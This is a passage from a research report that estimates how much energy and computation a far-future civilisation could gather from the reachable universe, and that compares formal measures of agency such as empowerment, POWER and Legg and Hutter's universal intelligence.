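4. The settlement aims the beam at the place where the receiver will be when the light arrives, billions of years later. The beam carries at least 10^40 watts, as much as 26 trillion Suns, for one or two billion years.
5. The home civilisation builds a receiver for each beam, perhaps six light-years in radius so that the power is spread thinly enough to handle. It then stores the energy, for instance as antimatter or in the spin of black holes.

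The plan's practical limit is about 5 billion light-years, because settlements further out would have too little time to process their galaxies before the cutoff. Under the plan, the home civilisation could retrieve an estimated 1–8% of the energy within reach.

The plan's numbers point to the bottom of that range, or below it. A sphere 5 billion light-years in radius holds less than 4% of the volume that 0.9c probes could settle. Converting 30–40% of the mass there into energy would give a little over 1% of the mass-energy the civilisation could reach. Light from the edge would lose nearly half its energy on the way, because the expansion of space stretches it. Sandberg and colleagues briefly consider beaming energy home, and assume that only half of it could go inwards because momentum has to balance. If they are right, the yield is well below 1%.

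That would still be a huge amount of energy, and storing it would be a problem. Suppose about 560 million galaxies each delivered as much energy as there is in the mass of 20 billion Suns. The total would collapse into a black hole if it were packed into a region less than about 3.5 million light-years in radius, which is further than the distance to Andromeda. The plan therefore spreads the store over hundreds of millions of light-years around a small central civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues quote a rule for which structures survive the expansion of the universe, and by that rule this much mass could hold itself together out to about 500 million light-years. But power from the edge might take hundreds of millions of years to reach the centre.

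The social assumptions may be even more demanding than the physics. Each settlement has to follow instructions for billions of years, give up its own galaxy, and fire a beam at people who cannot correct its aim. The home civilisation has to build billions of receivers in the right places on schedule. The plan also assumes that its designers have fully solved the problem of giving the probes lasting goals. Its author, who is not a physicist, calls the scenario extremely speculative and expects it may contain mistakes. He also accepts that a civilisation that cared equally about its distant settlements should not beam anything home, because the settlements could use the energy where they are without the losses.

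### Moving matter, or moving the centre

Another option is to send the matter itself. Sandberg and colleagues calculate how much would be left if settlements turned part of it into exhaust to push the rest towards home. The matter would have to travel faster than the expansion carries it away, and the fuel needed rises steeply with speed. Even with a perfect engine, only 58% of the original mass would remain after accelerating to half the speed of light, and only a third at 0.8c.

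If every settlement could start sending mass home immediately, about 35% of the mass within range would arrive. But the settlers have to travel out first, and by then everything is further away and receding faster. Allowing for an outward journey at the speed of light reduces the share to 7.7%, or about 2,700 times the mass of a typical supercluster. This figure assumes that dark matter and thin gas can serve as fuel and cargo. Without them, the total falls about a hundredfold, and lifting matter away from galaxy clusters reduces it further. The calculation also leaves out the fuel needed to stop at the destination.

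In *Life Versus Dark Energy*, Hooper (2018) suggests a more modest version, in which a civilisation surrounds individual stars with collectors and uses each star's light to propel it home. The best candidates have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass. Heavier stars would burn out on the way, and lighter ones would be too dim to overcome the expansion of space. With a top speed of 0.1c, the civilisation could gather stars from up to about 210 million light-years away. Hooper estimates that 30 billion years from now, the Local Group would have several thousand times as much starlight as it otherwise would.

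This estimate optimistically assumes that the engine turns all the energy in a star's light into the star's motion, which would bring a star like the Sun to 0.012c in a billion years. Reflecting the light in one direction would give it less than a hundredth of that speed. To reach the higher speed, the engine would have to expel some of the star's own matter as propellant, and Hooper doesn't explain how a civilisation would do this.

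Moving the civilisation might be easier than moving the stars. *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018), a reply to Hooper, recommends migrating to a rich cluster of galaxies, where gravity has already gathered the matter. By Ord's figures, the Virgo cluster is about 50 million light-years away and has around 1,000 galaxies, compared with 55 in the Local Group, and larger clusters lie further off. Moving to a cluster gains less than Hooper's scheme promises, but it needs only a journey that any intergalactic civilisation would already know how to make. A civilisation that wanted one lasting centre would be sensible to settle in a cluster first and then decide whether bringing in more stars was worth the effort.

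### Three totals to keep apart

"How much could a civilisation have?" therefore has at least three answers. For one with 0.9c probes, they are:

- **What it can settle:** about 15 billion galaxies.
- **What can be in contact with home:** about 2.1 billion galaxies if one signal is enough, but only 15 million if contact means at least ten signals in sequence.
- **What can serve one centre:** about 1,000 galaxies in a cluster like Virgo, with no hauling. Beaming could add energy from some 560 million more, at a heavy loss and with engineering that may never work.

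Claims that expansion would multiply our resources billions of times rely on the first total, which suits aims that need no contact. The second suits someone who wants knowledge from distant places, and its size depends on how much conversation they need. Only the third is relevant to a single project that needs its resources in one place, and it is about 15 million times smaller than the first if no resources are hauled in.

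## Converting matter and energy into computation

A civilisation that knows how many galaxies it can use still has to work out how much computation they would support. Physics limits how little energy a computer can use, how fast it can run and how much it can store. For ordinary computers, energy is by far the tightest limit.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer cannot erase information for free. Before the erasure a bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in either case, so the memory has fewer possible states than it had. Total disorder (entropy) never falls, so the surroundings have to become more disordered to make up for it, usually by taking in heat. The least energy that will do this for one bit is

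E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm day, kT ln 2 is about 2.9×10^-21 joules.

The Sun gives out 3.8×10^26 watts. Dividing that by the energy needed to erase one bit gives about 1.3×10^47 erasures a second at 300 K. The efficiency quoted in Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021), 3.5×10^13 bit operations per erg, gives the same number. At 2.7 K, the temperature of today's background radiation, the Sun could power about 1.5×10^49 erasures a second, which agrees with *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

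Both figures are ideal limits. An average modern computer uses millions of times the minimum energy, according to *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023). Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits* estimates that chips could become about a million times more efficient as they approach Landauer's limit.

The colder figure has a further problem. As the astronomer Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, points out, machines around a star have to radiate away all the energy they absorb, because storing a star's output would soon tear them apart. If they form a sphere of radius R, its temperature is

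T = T* × √(R*/R)

where T* and R* are the star's surface temperature and radius. Around the Sun, a sphere at 300 K would be 1.7 times as far out as the Earth. A sphere at 2.7 K would have a radius of a third of a light-year, and the background radiation would still keep it slightly warmer than that. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance would need about one Earth mass of material. At a third of a light-year, the same thickness would take the mass of more than a thousand Suns.

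Refrigerating the computer would not reduce the total energy needed to erase a bit. A colder machine needs less energy for the erasure itself, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump the heat out to the warmer surroundings.

It is hard to get much more computation out of a single star by building a bigger machine around it. For large spheres, Wright finds that computation grows only as the fourth root of the sphere's mass, so doubling the material adds about 20%, and doubling the computation takes sixteen times the material. If a civilisation takes the extra material to an unused star instead, it can double its computation by doubling its material. A builder with plenty of material therefore has a reason to spread out even if space is perfectly uniform.

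Some writers have proposed nested spheres, called Matrioshka brains, in which each layer runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright shows that nesting adds no computation at Landauer's limit, because the outermost sphere could do as much alone. Nesting might still help machines that are much less efficient than the limit allows.

### Limits on speed and storage

A computer's maximum speed depends on how much energy it contains, whether or not it uses any up. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the mass-energy of a one-kilogram computer took part in the computation, the limit would be about 5×10^50 operations a second.

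*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers this limit a thousandfold for a computer that works in parallel and a billionfold for one that works in sequence. A more realistic one-kilogram computer, using atomic nuclei as bits, could perform about 10^40 operations a second.

Even that rate would require far more power than anyone could supply if every operation erased a bit. At 300 K, the kilogram would need about 3×10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Unless its computers mostly avoid erasure, a civilisation will run short of power, or of ways to shed heat, long before it reaches the limit on computing speed.

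The amount of data a piece of matter can store depends on how many of its states a computer can tell apart. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković consider a memory the size of a supercluster, built from 10^43 kilograms of matter. They conclude that, because matter is made of atoms, this memory could in practice hold at most about 10^69 bits, or roughly one per atom. At that density, a memory with the mass of the Sun would hold about 10^56 bits.

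The theoretical ceiling is much higher. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, apply the holographic bound, which limits the information in a region according to its surface area, and get about 10^77 bits for the mass of the Sun. This bound grows as the square of the mass, so doubling a memory's mass could in theory quadruple its capacity, instead of doubling it as the usual rule would predict. But a memory at this limit would be a black hole, and nobody knows how to read data out of one.

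### What reversible computing avoids

Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information. A computer that adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the 5 has lost some, because 1 and 4 would have given the same result. If it also keeps one of the original numbers, it can reverse the addition, which then has no physical minimum energy requirement.

Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done reversibly. The machine saves all its intermediate results and copies out the answer. It then runs every step in reverse until its memory returns to its starting state. It has to use energy only to prepare the memory and record the answer.

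Correcting errors still takes some energy. Heat and quantum effects occasionally flip a bit, and a computer that corrects the error must eventually erase its record of it. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, explain that in the most realistic models, friction also creates entropy when a computation runs forward at any finite speed. The amount per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes, so halving the speed halves the entropy per step. But if errors happen at a constant rate, slower steps also allow more errors per step. A computer with a limited supply of energy therefore has a best speed, at which friction and error correction together use the least energy per step.

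If friction accounts for most of the energy that computing uses, computation rises in full proportion to resources only when hardware and power increase together. A civilisation with four times as many processors but no more power could run each processor at half speed, which would double the total number of steps per second. Four times the power with the same processors would also only double it. Acquiring a second galaxy like the first would double both hardware and power, and so double computation.

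### Why published totals differ so widely

Bostrom conservatively estimates that a civilisation from Earth could ever perform about 10^85 operations. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, the physicists Krauss and Starkman put the upper limit for a civilisation in an accelerating universe at 1.35×10^120 bits processed. The two figures differ by a factor of about 10^35, although both rely on Landauer's limit.

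In a passage of *Superintelligence* that LessWrong reprinted as *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, Bostrom imagines collectors around every reachable star, powering computers that run close to Landauer's limit for as long as the star keeps its brightness. Pablo (2022), in an Effective Altruism Forum entry, gives Bostrom's range for the number of reachable stars as 10^18 to 10^20. With 10^20 stars, 10^47 operations a second from each, and a lifetime of 10^18 seconds (about 30 billion years), the total is 10^85 operations. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for a reading group on the book, states the same figure and equates it to 10^58 simulated human lives.

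Bostrom calls his total a lower bound because it leaves out reversible computing, colder computers and every energy source except starlight. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold*, also calls the accompanying population estimates extremely conservative. Ord's later figure of 10^21 to 10^23 reachable stars would alone raise the total by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

Krauss and Starkman estimate the most information a single observer could ever process. In their scheme, self-replicating machines spread out at almost the speed of light and convert all the matter they meet into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporate at once. The machines then beam the radiation back to the observer. Because of the halfway limit on return signals and the energy light loses on the way, the observer collects only 1/64 of the energy now inside the horizon, or about 3.5×10^67 joules.

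The observer then uses this energy at the lowest temperature the universe will ever reach, about 2.7×10^-30 K. If the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, faint radiation from the horizon will keep everything at or above that temperature. Dividing the available energy by the energy each erasure requires at that temperature gives 1.35×10^120 erasures. Krauss and Starkman calculate that the total would be about a sixth as large if the distant machines computed on the spot and sent home only their results.

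The table separates the assumptions behind the two totals. Bostrom's energy and temperature follow from his figures for stars, lifetimes and operations.

| | Bostrom | Krauss and Starkman | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used | about 4×10^64 joules of starlight | 3.5×10^67 joules from converted matter | about 10^3 |
| Temperature | about 300 K | about 2.7×10^-30 K | about 10^32 |
| Total | 10^85 | 10^120 | 10^35 |

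Temperature accounts for 32 of the 35 orders of magnitude between the two estimates. The size of the region explains none of the gap, because Krauss and Starkman's total is larger even though their region is smaller. They count only energy that reaches home, while Bostrom also counts stars that could never send anything back. Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, so even 10^120 doesn't cap the number of steps that a reversible computer might take.

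The number 10^120 also appears in the physicist Seth Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe*, as the maximum number of operations the universe can have performed, on 10^90 bits, since it began. Lloyd counts every elementary change in matter as an operation and applies the limit on speed. His figure covers the past of the whole universe and does not estimate how much computation a civilisation could do in future.

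More practical designs give totals between the two extremes. For a single supercluster, Sandberg and colleagues estimate 10^93 erasures by a machine at 10^-8 K. It would use no more power than a large power station produces today, but it would have to run for about 6×10^44 years, and nobody knows whether ordinary matter lasts that long. If protons decay after 10^33 years, the machine must use its energy faster and so runs warmer. The paper gives a total of 10^80 erasures for this case, but its figures for power and temperature imply about 10^90.

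### Waiting for a colder universe

If a joule can power more computation at a lower temperature, a civilisation might do best to save its energy until the universe has cooled. Sandberg and colleagues call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers, and offer it as a reason why nobody has seen aliens. The oldest civilisations may have taken control of large regions long ago and then gone dormant.

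The expansion of space cools the background radiation exponentially. In about 1.4 trillion years it will be as cold as the radiation from the cosmological horizon, and a joule will then be enough to erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. By this estimate, the mass-energy of the Earth could eventually power more erasures than that of the observable universe could now.

A civilisation might reasonably stop waiting long before the universe reaches its final temperature. At about 10^-8 K, some 270 billion years from now, quantum effects replace heat as the main cause of memory errors, so further cooling no longer makes storage more reliable. A joule would then support about 270 million times as much computation as it does today. Computing at the final temperature of 10^-30 K would also be extremely slow, because a machine the size of a supercluster would need about 10^17 years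 to radiate away the heat from one erasure.

A computer also warms itself, so how fast it uses energy matters as well as when. Once its own heat is its main source of warmth, using a fixed store of energy 10,000 times more slowly gives ten times as many erasures in total.

Bennett and colleagues object that Sandberg and colleagues assume waste heat must go into the background radiation. They argue that a civilisation uses up negentropy, the amount of further disorder that its possessions could still absorb. For example, an engine running between a hot tank of gas and a cold one can erase bits until the two reach the same temperature, without releasing any heat to the sky. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of information, however warm the sky is.

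The universe today is full of differences like this, so there is plenty to use before waiting becomes worthwhile. Some existing heat sinks may be much colder than the background radiation. Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that the largest black holes have very cold horizons, and one with the mass of a billion Suns will stay colder than the background radiation for another 520 billion years. A heat sink of this kind would be very hard to engineer, but the possibility supports the objection.

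Waiting does pay, on Bennett and colleagues' account, once everything a civilisation owns has settled at a single temperature. The only difference left to use is then the one between its possessions and the sky. They give the number of erasures available from it as

N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (x − 1 − ln x)

where C is the heat capacity of the possessions and x is their temperature divided by the sky's. If the possessions are at 300 K and the sky is at 3 K, the part in the second brackets is about 94. If the civilisation waits until the sky is at 0.3 K, it is about 992. A civilisation that takes the 94 at once and then uses each small difference as soon as it appears gets almost nothing more, because its possessions cool along with the sky.

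So a civilisation has reason to delay its computing only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up the differences within that matter. Even then, it could postpone the wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in insulated containers and dumping disorder there too. The containers need only inert material, so Bennett and colleagues see the cooling of the universe as an extra reason to acquire as much matter as possible, including matter useless as fuel.

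The objection removes the reason for lying dormant now, but the late total is still enormous in Bennett and colleagues' model. When x is very large, N is close to the heat energy of the possessions divided by kT ln 2, where T is the sky's final temperature. This is essentially the calculation that Sandberg and colleagues made. Bennett and colleagues are unsure whether this total could be reached in a realistic universe, where insulation is imperfect and the thinning radiation absorbs heat ever more slowly.

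Computing now reduces the total computation a civilisation can do later unless it keeps its waste heat. Wright's spheres couldn't keep theirs, since they have to radiate it all away. But starlight carries away so little of a star's mass that a civilisation could run its computers on starlight for billions of years and still keep more than 99.9% of its mass-energy for later.

The value of waiting also depends on dark energy. In *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe* (2026), the minimum heat for erasing a bit is proportional to the rate of expansion, which levels off if dark energy stays constant. If dark energy faded away while expansion continued, the minimum would keep falling and waiting would be more valuable. If dark energy grew stronger, the horizon would warm up and a civilisation would do better to compute early. Krauss and Starkman find that in one such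 case, computing at distant sites would beat bringing the energy home by a factor of up to 10^10.

### Better machines or more galaxies

For the same machines, temperature and running time, total computation is roughly proportional to the matter a civilisation holds. The next table compares the gain from more galaxies with the gains from using each galaxy better. Each row assumes nothing else changes. The two rows about waiting also assume that the civilisation can store its energy and sheds its waste heat to the sky.

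| Change | Computation multiplied by about |
|---|---|
| From today's chips to Landauer's limit | 1 million |
| From 300 K to 2.7 K | 110 |
| From starlight to the whole mass of the stars | more than 1,000 |
| From today's sky to a sky at 10^-8 K | 270 million |
| From today's sky to the final temperature | 10^30 |
| From the Milky Way to every galaxy that 0.9c probes could settle | 15 billion |

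A civilisation with today's chips would gain more by perfecting them than by settling a hundred thousand galaxies. If it has a fixed amount of work to do, it could improve its machines and wait instead of acquiring any more territory. A single supercluster running at 10^-8 K would provide about a hundred million times as much computation as Bostrom's total for the whole reachable universe.

A civilisation that wants as much computation as possible has no such choice to make, because the gains multiply. It can copy a better design to every galaxy it holds, so a better design makes each additional galaxy provide more computation. Designs can improve only up to physical limits, and if dark energy stays constant, the universe will eventually stop cooling. After that, only more matter will help. Galaxies keep moving out of reach in the meantime, so such a civilisation should collect its matter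 early, even if it plans to do most of its computing late.

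## Choosing a measure of agency

Whether agency scales with computation depends on how one measures agency. Suppose a civilisation has a million memory cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and acquires a million more. This doubles the number of bits it can set but squares the number of patterns it can choose between. If the first million cells were enough for all its goals, the number of goals it can achieve hasn't changed. All three are reasonable measures of what the civilisation can do, but twice the computation gives twice the agency only on the first.

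Researchers in robotics, artificial intelligence and biology have proposed several ways to measure agency or something close to it. They assess how much control an agent's actions give it, how well it could do at many different goals, how well it copes with unfamiliar environments, or how far its goals extend in space and time.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), looked for a single quantity that would be useful to any animal or robot. They noticed that players of the board game Othello do better when they have more moves available, and that money and social status also widen a person's choices. Their measure, empowerment, is the most information that an agent's actions can convey to its own later observations:

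empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions and S is what the agent's sensors register after the last one. The mutual information I(A; S) is the average number of bits of information that S gives about A. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it does. In the original version, the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) describes a later version by Capdepuy in which the agent can respond to what it sees along the way.

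If each sequence of actions has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. An agent with a hundred possible actions that all seem to it to have the same effect has 0 bits of empowerment. An agent that can reliably produce either of two distinguishable results has 1 bit.

Klyubin and colleagues' first example is a uniform space. An agent on an endless square grid can stay where it is or move to one of four neighbouring cells at each step, and its sensor measures its position. It can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, or 61 in five steps. Its five-step empowerment is log2 61, or about 5.9 bits, wherever it starts.

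That result depends on the agent's sensor. If the agent can't tell the cells apart, it observes the same thing wherever it ends up, and its empowerment is 0 bits. So in undifferentiated space, moving gives an agent control only if it can keep track of where it is.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) point out in *Keep Your Options Open* that empowerment in a uniform grid grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A traveller who could go to any of a billion galaxies, instead of one, would gain only about 30 bits of empowerment.

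Empowerment rises faster when there is something to manipulate. When Klyubin and colleagues put a movable box on the grid, an agent close to it had up to 7.79 bits, or about 220 distinguishable outcomes, compared with 61 (5.93 bits) without the box. An agent that couldn't perceive the box still had 5.93 bits. An immovable box slightly reduced empowerment nearby because it blocked some paths.

### Making options from uniform material

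A civilisation that settled a galaxy could do far more than push one box. In an example of this report's own, an agent can set each of N cells to any of m states and can later read every cell. It can produce m^N different arrangements, so its empowerment is

log2(m^N) = N log2 m

If each cell has two states, 61 cells give 61 bits, about ten times as much as the agent gets from walking among them. Doubling the number of cells doubles the bits, so empowerment now grows in proportion to matter. The cells could be as small as single atoms, since Sandberg and colleagues put the practical limit on storage at roughly one bit per atom.

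This proportional growth requires the agent to tell the cells apart. If it can register only how many cells are in each state, N two-state cells give N + 1 distinguishable results. Its empowerment is then log2(N + 1) bits, and a billion times as many cells would add only about 30 bits.

The agent also needs enough ways to act. A formula in Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, implies that an agent with a fixed number of steps and possible actions per step has a maximum empowerment, however much matter surrounds it. To set more cells, it needs more machines or more time. Self-replicating probes could provide the machines.

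Finally, the results have to reach the agent's sensors. For an agent that stays at home, a settlement too distant to send back a signal adds 0 bits. If probes travel at 0.9c, about 85% of the galaxies a civilisation could settle are too distant.

### Control that serves no goal

Empowerment seems to capture something that people recognise as control. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was higher.

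The main objection is that empowerment includes control that nobody wants. In a companion paper, *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv imagine a creature in complete darkness that can produce a flash its own eyes can see. The flash raises the creature's empowerment whether or not it is useful.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a more extreme example. A person has one of four possible goals and three turns to achieve it. One robot assistant provides a board of seven switches but blocks all four goals. The person can flip one switch or do nothing on each turn, which gives 3 × log2 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. Another assistant freezes the switches and makes every goal achievable, but this gives only 3.7 bits. A robot trying to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore provide the useless board.

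The objection is especially serious if the cells are single atoms, because few goals depend on the state of any particular atom. *Active Inference* (2026) borrows an example from Polani that makes a similar point. A footballer can send the ball in many directions, but in front of an open goal only one is worth choosing.

According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), the value of empowerment for continuous actions and observations can also depend on how finely the sensors measure, and may be infinite in an idealised world without noise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) explains that the formula for a single agent doesn't directly extend to several interacting agents. Two rival civilisations therefore couldn't work out how much control each has just by adding up the bits in their territories.

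### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their measure, which they write as POWER, applies to a model world with a finite number of states and a set of actions that move an agent between them. A goal assigns a reward to each state. The calculation for a given starting state is:

1. Draw a goal at random from a chosen distribution of goals.
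2. Find the largest total reward the agent could collect by acting perfectly, with each step's reward worth γ times as much as it would have been a step earlier.
3. Subtract the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't change, and rescale the total to the size of one step's reward.
4. Average the result over all the goals in the distribution.

In symbols,

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

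where R(s) is the reward for the starting state s, V*(s) is the best total from there, and E is the average over goals. As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes perfectly patient and only its long-run reward matters. If it can choose any of k end states and stay there forever, its POWER is the expected worth of the best one.

Suppose the worth of each end state is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that all k end states are worth less than x is x^k, so the expected worth of the best one is k/(k + 1). Turner and colleagues give the values for one and two end states. The table's values for more than two are this report's extension.

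| End states to choose from | POWER if their worth is independent | POWER if they are equally good copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.5 |

The column for copies describes the choice between untouched galaxies if space is the same everywhere. All of them are equally valuable for any given goal, so having more to choose from doesn't help.

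An agent that can rearrange matter has more varied options, but it needs very little matter to get most of the benefit. Ten two-state cells have 1,024 possible arrangements. If the value of each arrangement is independent of the others, the agent's POWER is above 0.999, and the rest of the universe could add less than 0.001.

The result is very different if the goals reward quantity. Suppose the total value is the sum of the cells' values, each cell has two possible states, and the value of each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A cell outside the agent's control contributes 0.5 on average, while one the agent can set contributes about 0.67. Each extra cell under its control therefore adds about 0.17, however many it already has. POWER then grows in proportion to matter, but only because twice as much is twice as good under these goals.

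The choice of goals is therefore a serious problem for POWER as a measure. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that if the only goal is to be in a particular dead end, that dead end has the most POWER. They respond by considering every version of the goals that can be made by swapping rewards between states. They prove that, under certain symmetry conditions, a state with more options has more POWER than a state with fewer in at least as many of these versions as it has less. This supports the idea that options are usually useful, but it doesn't show how much an extra option adds, and real agents may not be equally likely to have every version of a goal.

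POWER also assumes perfect decisions. This implies, strangely, that everyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, since a perfect player would buy the winning one. Turner and colleagues therefore define another version, based on the best plan the agent knows. In their example, the agent can reach two of the five end states only by finding the single correct action among an astronomical number. If the end states have independent, uniform worths, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 0.5. This rises to 0.75 once it knows how to reach three of the end states, and to 0.83 once it knows how to reach all five.

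Computation can increase agency without more territory by helping an agent find options it already has. The benefit of additional computation depends on how quickly performance improves with it.

More POWER is also not always worth seeking. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent must choose between a move that leads to a POWER of 0.75 and one that leads to 0.67. The move that leads to less POWER is better for two-thirds of randomly drawn goals.

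### Performance across many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment in their sense is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. They include every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, as long as its total reward never exceeds 1. An agent's score is

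Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, V(π, μ) is the reward it can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum is over all environments. Each extra bit of length halves an environment's weight, so simple ones have the most influence.

Under this definition, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that learns which actions usually bring rewards would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and always chooses the action with the greatest expected reward, has the highest possible score. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer can calculate K exactly.

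Υ measures how well a civilisation's way of making decisions would work in all environments. Its galaxies are part of the one environment it lives in, so they don't affect the score directly. Acquiring a billion galaxies raises the score only if the civilisation uses them to make better decisions, and even then the improvement is limited because no agent can score higher than AIXI.

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave the amount of computation an agent uses out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that a rat with human abilities would be as intelligent as a human, not more intelligent because its brain is smaller. Pei Wang disagrees, and defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares the two definitions. Wang's may be better for comparing designs, but Legg and Hutter's is better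 for asking what extra resources would achieve, because it doesn't assume that resources are scarce.

The weights are harder to defend. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet the rest almost completely determine an agent's score. A civilisation could use a galaxy's worth of computation to master very complex problems and hardly change its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects Legg and Hutter's justification for the weights, which appeals to Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

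Another difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter, who created the measure, expected the choice between simple computers to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter show that an unlucky choice can make AIXI behave very badly, and conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

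### The reach of an agent's goals

The biologist Michael Levin measures the size of an agent's goals by its "cognitive light cone", which he defines in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019) as the boundary in space and time of the events that the agent can measure, model and try to affect. The name comes from physics, where a light cone contains everything that light from an event could reach. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) compares a bacterium, which tracks the sugar around it, with a human, who can work to stabilise world food prices over the next century.

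Levin developed the idea to explain how cells combine into larger agents. An axolotl, a kind of salamander, can regrow a limb cut off at any point along its length, and growth stops when the limb is the right size. No single cell has a goal as large as the length of a limb. Levin proposes that cells came to pursue such goals by exchanging electrical signals, which let them store information and make decisions as a group.

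If he is right, adding more parts doesn't enlarge an agent's reach unless the parts communicate and work towards a larger goal. A thousand galaxies whose inhabitants pursue only local goals would have no greater reach than one. Even if a civilisation's goals expanded to cover all its territory, their reach would grow more slowly than its resources, because a region with a billion times as many galaxies is only a thousand times as wide.

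Someone on Earth today can want to fill the reachable universe with happy lives, and even plan for it, without being able to do it. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* distinguishes the extent of an agent's aspirations from the states it can physically reach. Levin's later framework, in *Mind Everywhere*, also includes the range of options within which an agent acts and how competently it navigates them. These additions make the account more convincing, but they mean the light cone alone doesn't measure agency.

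*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* argues that even a thermostat has a minimal kind of goal, since complex goals must have evolved from simpler ones. But then a machine that only kept a beam pointed at a distant galaxy for a billion years would have an enormous light cone. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead grades goals by complexity, from a goal that an agent can pursue directly to goals that require it to balance many subgoals. It adds that more complex goals take more computing time and memory, so on this scale computation could matter even if the goal's physical extent stayed the same.

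Levin calls his measure only semi-quantitative. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* adds that the cone has many dimensions, and that space and time are a useful approximation of them. Without an agreed way to combine these dimensions, it isn't clear what twice as much reach would mean.

### Why the measures disagree

The next table shows what each measure implies for a civilisation that expands from one galaxy to a billion identical ones. The calculations are this report's own and assume the civilisation can communicate with and control all its territory.

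| What the measure counts | Effect of having a billion times as many galaxies |
|---|---|
| Empowerment from choosing which galaxy to visit | About 30 more bits |
| Empowerment from setting and reading every cell | A billion times as many bits |
| POWER over untouched galaxies that are copies | No change |
| POWER over arrangements of independent worth | Almost no change, because it is already close to 1 |
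| POWER when goals add up over cells | About a billion times the gain from control |
| Legg and Hutter's score | No change unless the civilisation makes better decisions |
| Radius of the cognitive light cone | Up to a thousand times as large |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether people think of uniform space as a set of places to choose from or as raw material. Choosing between places offers almost nothing, because no place is better than another, but a huge number of things can be made from the material. Similarly, it doesn't matter which part of a blank sheet of paper one looks at, but a larger sheet has room for more possible drawings.

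The remaining disagreement is about whether those extra possibilities matter. If agency means bringing about the outcomes one aims at, POWER based on the plans an agent actually knows seems the best of these measures. It includes both the agent's resources and its ability to use them. Empowerment includes useless control, Legg and Hutter's score leaves out possessions, and the light cone can be large for an agent that achieves nothing. But anyone who uses POWER has to specify the goals, because more matter keeps helping with goals that reward quantity, while a small amount may be enough for goals that need only one good arrangement.

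### Resources as a summary of future options

Some researchers argue that resources are useful for so many goals because they summarise what an agent will be able to do in the distant future. They start from the fact that most details of an object have no predictable effect far away. The gas inside a star is always churning, but distant stars respond only to broad features such as the star's mass and position. An agent that doesn't care about the gas itself therefore needs to control only those features.

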